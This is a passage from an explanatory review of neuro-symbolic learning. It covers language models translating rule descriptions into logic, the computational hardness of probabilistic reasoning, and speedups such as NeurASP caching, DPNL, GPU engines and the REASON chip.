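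Adding subtraction and multiplication, as in NSIL, makes the task harder, but Rader and Russo point out that the resulting set is still a tiny part of all possible functions. More complicated tasks, such as card games, need even more information in the template, and Rader and Russo conclude that real-world tasks would require a lot of manual engineering.

Their survey covers 23 frameworks that combine neural networks with ASP, and they counted how many depend on hand-written rules:

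- In 11 frameworks, people write the ASP rules.
- Six use the rule learners ILASP or FastLAS, and five of these six need templates like the one above. The sixth, LLM2LAS, automates part of that work.
- The remaining six generate all their rules. One of them, NeSyFOLD, extracts rules from the last layer of an image classifier, but a person or another model still has to name the concepts in them. The other five use language models to write the rules.

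These counts cover only ASP. Popper needs only a list of predicates, although choosing the right list already takes some knowledge of the answer.

### Can a language model write the rules from a description?

Many people can explain a rule in ordinary words but cannot write it in logic. In October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues published a benchmark, auto-nesy-bench, to test whether language models can translate such explanations into logic. It has 18 tasks, including the X-ray and driving tasks. For each, the model receives a description of the rule and a list of yes-or-no variables with their meanings, and has to write a formula.

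MNIST addition has 39 variables, ten for the possible digits in each of the two images and 19 for the possible sums. The detailed description has four lines. The first three require the first digit, the second digit and the sum to each have exactly one value, and the fourth requires the sum to equal the two digits added together. The brief description contains only the fourth line. A model that took it literally could write a formula that allows an image to show both a 3 and a 5.

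The correct formula has 364 clauses, each a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. One clause states that the first image shows at least one digit, and 45 more prevent it from showing two different digits at once. The second image needs another 46 clauses, and the sum needs 172. The last 100 clauses link each pair of digits to its sum. DeepProbLog covers those 100 with one rule because its rules contain variables. The benchmark uses propositional logic, which has no variables that stand for objects, so the formula needs a separate clause for each pair.

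Bortolotti and colleagues scored each formula by comparing the combinations of values it allows with those the expert's formula allows. The F1 score is 1 if the two sets are the same. With detailed descriptions, the best of the 11 open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.79 across prompts and output formats. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.71, while the older Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored only 0.04. The benchmark does not include the strongest commercial models, which would probably do better.

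The models did better when the person's description was detailed (average F1 of 0.46 across all models) than when it was brief (0.33). They also did better when they wrote Python code that generates the clauses (0.58 with the best library) than when they wrote the clauses directly (0.36).

The size of the problem matters too. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.32 on 85 scheduling problems and puzzles that have 58,673 variables on average, compared with 32 in auto-nesy-bench. It scored 0.96 on a set of short logic puzzles, where each sentence corresponds closely to one clause.

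#### From formulas to predictions

Bortolotti and colleagues then built the generated formulas into semantic probabilistic layers, which make it impossible for a network to break a rule. They used the best settings from the earlier tests. gpt-oss-120b wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of these allowed exactly the same combinations as the expert's formula. Smaller models often wrote no usable formula. Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters, failed on six tasks, and Qwen3, with 8 billion, failed on seven.

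Predictors built on the usable formulas were almost as good as those built on expert formulas, with an average F1 difference below 0.03. On some tasks, F1 was up to 0.09 lower even though the generated formula was equivalent to the expert's. At least part of the difference must therefore come from something other than wrong rules, such as variation between training runs.

The few wrong formulas suggest that a rule that is too strict does more harm than one that is too loose. A semantic probabilistic layer can never predict an output that its rule excludes. In the traffic example, the correct rule allows seven of the eight combinations of green, clear and forward. If a model misread it as "forward if and only if the light is green and the road is clear", the rule would allow only four, and the layer could never predict that a car moves forward at an amber light.

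A formula that is too loose might allow all eight combinations. The network could then predict that the car stays put at a green light with a clear road. But if the training data contain no such case, the network can learn to give it a low probability. Without the rule, the network has less help and no guarantee of avoiding this prediction, but it can still give the correct answers.

Qwen3's formula for a task with simple shapes allowed only 2% of the valid combinations, and the predictor's F1 fell by 0.11. F1 also fell by 0.04 and 0.05 with the other two models' formulas, which were equivalent to the correct one, so the strictness of Qwen3's formula probably does not explain the whole drop. In a path-finding task, two models wrote formulas that allowed 1.75 times as many combinations as the correct one, and F1 fell by only 0.03 and 0.01. These tests used data similar to the training data.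 A loose rule could do more harm in unfamiliar situations, where the network has not learned which combinations to avoid.

#### What people still did

Even in this benchmark, people chose the concepts. The models received every variable with its meaning, so the results do not show whether a model could decide that a driving system needs a concept for "road clear". The results also do not show whether a model could write a rule with variables, such as the ambulance rule.

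The researchers also worked hard on the descriptions. Two of them wrote descriptions independently, first in the role of an expert and then as a non-expert who knew the task, and compared their versions line by line until they agreed. An ordinary user would probably take less care, and would have no expert formula to check the result against. The system returns syntax errors to the model for correction, but a formula with the wrong meaning produces no error message. Bortolotti and colleagues see the method as a help for experts, who can read and correct a generated formula.

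### Translation is not induction

A language model that turns a description into a formula has not learned the rule from examples. Rader and Russo make the same point about the language-model systems in their survey, most of which write a new program for every question. The question already contains the information, and the model only changes its form so that a solver can deduce the answer. A rule learner such as NSIL produces a single program that has to fit the whole dataset.

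StepGame is a set of puzzles about positions on a grid. A puzzle might state that A is directly above B and that B is directly to the left of C, then ask where A is relative to C. A language model turns each sentence into a fact. A general rule then adds up the steps, one up and one to the left, so A is diagonally up and to the left of C. People wrote that rule in the systems that Rader and Russo compare, whereas induction would mean finding it from many solved puzzles.

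| System | Who provides the general rules | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+ASP | people, as fixed ASP code | 93% | 93% | 88% | – |
| DSPy-ASP | people, but the model may revise them | 94% | 88% | 80% | – |
| CLM-ASP | people, as text that the model has to copy | 80% | 65% | – | 1% |
| Llama 3 without ASP | nobody | 45% | 29% | – | 0% |

The system whose model writes the least did best on the longer puzzles. CLM-ASP's model writes the entire program, but its prompt contains all the necessary rules, and most of its errors came from copying them incorrectly. Its developers had calibrated it only on puzzles of up to five steps, and Rader and Russo attribute its failure on 15-step puzzles to this.

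Hand-written rules can be reused across tasks. LLM+ASP's module for locations, for example, also works for navigation and path-finding problems. Its developers also used the system to find errors in StepGame that a network trained on the puzzles would learn to fit. Over 10% of the puzzles contain contradictory statements.

Translating a problem into a logic program is useful even when the model also writes the rules. GPT-ASP, which builds an ASP program for each puzzle in several stages, solved 92% of a set of logic grid puzzles, while GPT-4 without a program solved 21%. Its developers wrote no ASP rules by hand, but they put instructions and a few solved puzzles in the prompt.

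In LLM2LAS, a language model turns short stories and questions into facts, and the inductive learner ILASP searches for rules that answer the questions. The developers wrote only two lines of ASP by hand, and a program generates the limits on the search from the model's output. The system solved 13 of the 20 types of task in bAbI, a collection of simple reasoning questions. A later version, in which a language model also sets the limits, solved 15, or 17 with extra hand-written knowledge. For the remaining three, the space of possible rules was too large for ILASP to find a solution.

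## What limits the size of the problems?

ILASP failed on three of the bAbI task types in the previous section because it had too many possible rules to search. The size of neuro-symbolic problems is limited by the computation needed for rule search and for inference, which means applying rules that are already fixed. Inference can require more computation than a computer can handle, even when the only rule is addition. Deductive methods need only inference, while inductive methods need both because testing a candidate rule also takes inference.

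### Why counting is hard

Exact deductive methods such as DeepProbLog rely on weighted model counting. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, illustrate it with the formula "(a or b) and (not b or c)", where a, b and c are true with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. Four of the eight truth assignments satisfy the formula, and their probabilities add up to 0.475.

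If all three variables had a probability of 0.5, every assignment would have a probability of 1/8. The total would be 4/8, so the formula has four solutions. A program that did weighted model counting quickly could therefore count the solutions of any formula quickly. Weighted model counting is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of such counting problems, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. Any one of several alternative proofs gives a solution, but counting all the solutions requires working out how the proofs overlap.

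Computing the gradient is no easier than counting. The rate at which the total changes with the probability of a is the total with a fixed as true minus the total with a fixed as false, which here is 0.925 − 0.025 = 0.9. Each gradient therefore takes two counts, and Maene and colleagues prove that a fast method for gradients would also give a fast method for counting.

DeepProbLog compiles the formula into a circuit, and this is the hard step, which may take exponential time. Evaluating the circuit then takes time proportional to its size, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the inputs. The circuit depends only on the rules and the label, so it can be reused when the network's probabilities change. Dubrovin and colleagues measured the effect of this reuse in XLOG, which runs logic programs on a graphics processor (GPU). With 256 pairs of MNIST images, the first pass through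 the data took 71.7 seconds, and each later pass took 0.25 seconds.

### How quickly the readings multiply

For each label, NeurASP uses a solver to list every reading of the images that fits, without compiling anything. A reading assigns one concept to each image. In MNIST addition, only about five readings fit each sum on average. If the question is whether a 7 appears among four images, 3,439 of the 10,000 readings fit "yes" and 6,561 fit "no". With five images, 40,951 fit "yes" and 59,049 fit "no". In the card game Follow Suit, as calculated earlier, about 1.6 million readings fit each label.

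Rader and Russo (2026), in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, made NeurASP much faster without changing what it computes. In MNIST addition, the original program called the solver once for each of the 30,000 training pairs, although the list of readings depends only on the sum. The new version calls it once for each of the 19 possible sums and stores the results. It also replaces nested loops with array operations, which cut the time to calculate the gradient for 10,000 readings from 24 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

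They tested it on MNIST tasks and on photographs of playing cards, where each of the 52 cards has its own value and the label is the total.

| Task | Readings per label | Original NeurASP | New version | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 5 | 10 min | 27 s | 97% |
| Is a given digit among five images? | 50,000 | 4 h 13 min | 12 min | 98% |
| Total of two cards | 27 | 46 min | 6 min | 97% |
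| Total of three cards | 950 | about 4 days (estimate) | 2 h 6 min | 83% |
| Total of four cards | 40,130 | over 100 days (estimate) | 17 h 52 min | 60% |

The drop to 60% is less severe than it looks, because the network still recognised 86% of the individual cards in the four-card task. If its errors were independent, it would read all four cards correctly 55% of the time. But accuracy varied by about nine percentage points between runs. Rader and Russo attribute this to the many wrong readings that fit each label, since training can settle on any of them.

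Reasoning also no longer takes up most of the time in the card tasks. In the four-card task, it took about a third of the 18 hours, and the rest went to work such as loading photographs and running the network.

Beyond a certain size, faster code does not help, because the gradient carries little information. In their survey, Rader and Russo warn that this can happen when a problem has hundreds of thousands of answer sets. For example, NeurASP did no better than guessing on Follow Suit, even with the correct rule.

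### Can approximate gradients avoid the problem?

Training tolerates some error in the gradient, so an estimate might be enough. Maene and colleagues look for estimates that are very likely to be within a set percentage of the true gradient. The error has to be relative because the correct answer often has a probability close to zero at the start of training, so an estimator that always returned zero would have a tiny absolute error and the network would learn nothing. They prove that guaranteeing a small relative error is NP-hard in general. Formulas that are lists of alternative proofs are an exception, but that helps only if a system can list all the proofs.

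The simplest estimate comes from sampling a digit for each image according to the network's probabilities and checking whether the digits fit the label. Suppose eight images show the numbers 1720 and 2196, and the label is their sum, 3916. An untrained network gives all digits about the same probability, and only 3,917 of the 100 million possible readings of the images add up to 3916. About one sample in 25,500 therefore fits, and the rest give the network no information about how to reach the label.

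Sampling becomes practical once the network is confident. Maene and colleagues trained a network on sums like this one with exact gradients and compared them with sampled gradients during training. The sampled gradients were useless at first but closely matched the exact ones after about 700 steps. However, the network reached that point by training on exact gradients. Maene and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, sampling becomes efficient only once the network classifies nearly every variable correctly, and the share of mistakes it can make shrinks as the problem grows. Labelling a few of the digits does not remove this difficulty.

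Their own estimator, WeightME, samples only assignments that satisfy the formula, in proportion to their probability. In the example with a, b and c, a is true in 97% of such samples, although its probability is only 0.5, so training should raise the probability of a. The number of samples needed does not grow with the size of the formula, but drawing them requires a solver to find satisfying assignments, and the solver can take exponential time.

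Maene and colleagues compared the estimates with exact gradients on 274 formulas from a yearly model counting competition and on 100 problems based on road rules for self-driving cars. In their scores, 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | Competition formulas (average for each of three years) | Road rules |
|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 samples | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.96 |
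| Fuzzy logic, product formulas | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Fuzzy logic, minimum and maximum | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.19 |
| The 100 best partial assignments | ran out of time | 0.69 |
| Plain sampling, 10,000 samples | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.01 |

In a second test, the fast methods had to adjust the probabilities until a formula was almost certainly true. None of them managed this consistently on 33 of the easier formulas, even with 10,000 steps.

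These results are biased toward exact methods, because Maene and colleagues used only competition formulas that exact solvers could handle. The formulas are also harder than most neuro-symbolic tasks. On MNIST addition, as described earlier, Scallop learned well while keeping only the single most probable proof. Approximation works when one reading soon stands out from the others, but nobody has a fast method that is guaranteed to work when no reading stands out.

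### Ruling out many readings at once

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing readings one by one. Its program fixes the digits one image at a time. After each step, a checker returns one of three results: every way of completing the reading produces the label, no way does, or it cannot yet establish either. The program continues only in the third case.

Suppose the images show 28 and 35, with the label 63. If the program reads the units digits as 8 and 4, the sum must end in 2, so it can discard that pair with all 100 readings of the tens digits. Only 10 of the 100 pairs of units digits give a sum ending in 3, so this check eliminates 9,000 of the 10,000 readings. A checker that eliminates fewer readings early makes the search longer but never makes the result wrong.

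The program can also stop early and report a range that contains the true probability. If the readings accepted so far have a total probability of 0.42 and the undecided ones 0.10, the true probability lies between 0.42 and 0.52. Scallop's top-k method gives no such upper limit because it discards proofs without recording their total probability.

Valentin and colleagues tested this on adding two numbers made of MNIST digits. The table gives the share of correct sums and the reasoning time per training example. A-NeSI trains a second neural network to predict the result of the reasoning, and the table shows its best version at each size.

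| Digits per number | Possible readings | DeepProbLog | DPNL, exact | DPNL, time limit | A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 91.0%, 0.48 s | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 89.5%, 0.02 s |
| 3 | 10⁶ | timed out | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 78.0%, 0.02 s |
| 4 | 10⁸ | timed out | 83.2%, 6.1 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 65.8%, 0.03 s |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | timed out | timed out | 72.3%, 1.9 s | 70.2%, 0.01 s |

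The exact search takes more than ten times as long with each added digit. A time limit lowers accuracy by about one percentage point at most and makes eight digits possible, though accuracy then has a standard deviation of 26 points between runs. The comparison puts A-NeSI at a disadvantage, since its developers reported 92.6% accuracy on four digits after much longer training.

A time limit that is slightly too short can prevent learning. On the task of deciding whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku is valid, a limit of 0.06 seconds per puzzle gave 53% accuracy, close to guessing. A limit of 0.08 seconds gave 88%, and longer limits added little.

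Addition does not need a search, because only the carry connects one column with the next. A program written for this task could work through the columns one at a time, with 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries in each. For eight-digit numbers, that is 1,600 combinations instead of 10¹⁶, and the result is exact. #P-hardness describes the worst case, and addition is much easier than that. General methods give up such shortcuts so that they can accept any rule.

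### Clustering the images first

Embed2Sym avoids readings during training. Like Embed2Rule, it trains an ordinary network on the final answers and clusters the network's internal representations of the images. Embed2Rule then uses a vision model to name the clusters, while Embed2Sym uses an answer set program to search for the match between clusters and concepts that gives the most correct answers. Rader and Russo report that Embed2Sym can tell whether a digit appears among 20 images, which even the faster NeurASP cannot do.

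The number of concepts limits Embed2Sym, which has to match clusters to concepts. Ten clusters can be matched to ten digits in 3.6 million ways, but 52 clusters can be matched to 52 cards in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways. In the card tests, Embed2Sym timed out after 24 hours, even with only two cards per example. NeurASP therefore works better with many concepts, and Embed2Sym works better with many images.

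### GPUs and special chips

Several projects move the reasoning onto the GPU, where the network already runs. Valentin and colleagues describe KLay, which arranges compiled circuits so that a GPU can evaluate them in parallel, and Lobster, which compiles programs like Scallop's for the GPU. XLOG also builds the circuit on the GPU and proves that it matches the formula.

The gains depend heavily on problem size. On five small programs, XLOG took about 0.8 seconds per question, and ProbLog2, an established program that runs on a CPU, was 45 to 100 times faster. XLOG has a fixed start-up overhead, so it is worthwhile only for large problems or many repetitions. In a separate test, the correctness proof took about 99% of the compilation time. Avoiding data transfers between the CPU and the GPU shortened a training step by up to 16%.

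Timings are also hard to compare across machines. Dubrovin and colleagues measured one pass of Scallop's training at 32 seconds on one machine and 55 seconds on another with the same type of GPU and twice as many processor cores. For that reason, they made no claim about relative speed.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, argue that GPUs are poorly suited to logical and probabilistic reasoning. This reasoning took between 35% and 64% of the running time in the six systems they examined, which included Google's geometry prover AlphaGeometry. Matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, used 97% of the GPU's computing throughput, while logical operations used 15% because they jump around in memory and branch unpredictably.

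Wan and colleagues designed a chip called REASON that works alongside the GPU and does only the reasoning. In simulations, it was 12 times as fast as a desktop GPU and 51 times as fast as a small GPU for devices such as robots. They present these as gains for the whole system, which is hard to reconcile with their own measurements. AlphaGeometry spends 36% of its time running its language model, so even an infinitely fast reasoning chip would make the whole system only 2.8 times as fast. The figures are more plausible for the reasoning part alone.

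They also remove redundant conditions from formulas and drop branches that carry little probability. This pruning saved 32% of memory on average and lowered accuracy by at most one point. It shortened running times by 13% to 22% without the new chip.

### The cost of searching for rules

Marra and colleagues describe rule search as NP-complete, which is correct for ordinary logic programs. The rules and facts of such a program entail a single set of conclusions, so a computer can quickly check a proposed set of ground rules.

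ILASP's task is harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) because its programs can have many answer sets, and an example may require that something is false in all of them. Suppose ILASP is learning the rules of Sudoku, and one example is a partly filled grid that should have no solution. To check each set of rules it considers, ILASP has to rule out every way of filling in the grid, which is itself a hard problem.

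This is a drawback of a more expressive language. In their survey, Rader and Russo cite a proof by Law and colleagues that learning answer set programs covers the other forms of inductive logic programming. They add that a simpler language would be better for the many test tasks, such as addition, that do not need this power. Datalog, on which Scallop builds, leaves out functions, so its programs always finish and can use fast database techniques. NeuralFastLAS similarly gives up recursive rules in exchange for needing only a single search.

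Faster inference helps a rule learner less than it helps a system with fixed rules, for two reasons. First, as rules get longer, the number of candidate rules grows too fast for any fixed speed-up to offset. With the 250 possible conditions in the earlier example, there are 49 times as many rule bodies with five conditions as with four. If each test ran a hundred times as fast, a learner that tried every body could add only about one more condition in the same time.

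Second, much of the gain in inference comes from reuse, which requires the rules to stay the same. NeurASP's stored readings and XLOG's circuits are valid for only one set of rules, so if NSIL used them, it would have to rebuild them whenever it revised its rule. In one of XLOG's tests, three passes through the data took 89 seconds when the system compiled the circuit once and 243 seconds when it compiled a new one for each pass. Systems that keep all their candidate rules and adjust weights on them, such as ∂ILP and NeuralFastLAS, could reuse a single circuit throughout training, but it would have to cover every candidate and so would be much larger.

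Few of the faster engines learn rules. Dubrovin and colleagues list DeepProbLog, Scallop and Lobster as unable to find the structure of rules, and the six systems in the REASON tests all apply existing rules. XLOG can learn rules, though its developers call this part a beta version. In one artificial test, a new way of scoring candidate rule bodies on the GPU took 7 milliseconds instead of 52. Part of this 7.2-fold speed-up came from the older method running unusually slowly on that GPU, since an earlier test had found a 5.6-fold speed-up. XLOG's search for rules about meetings between ships ran entirely on a CPU.
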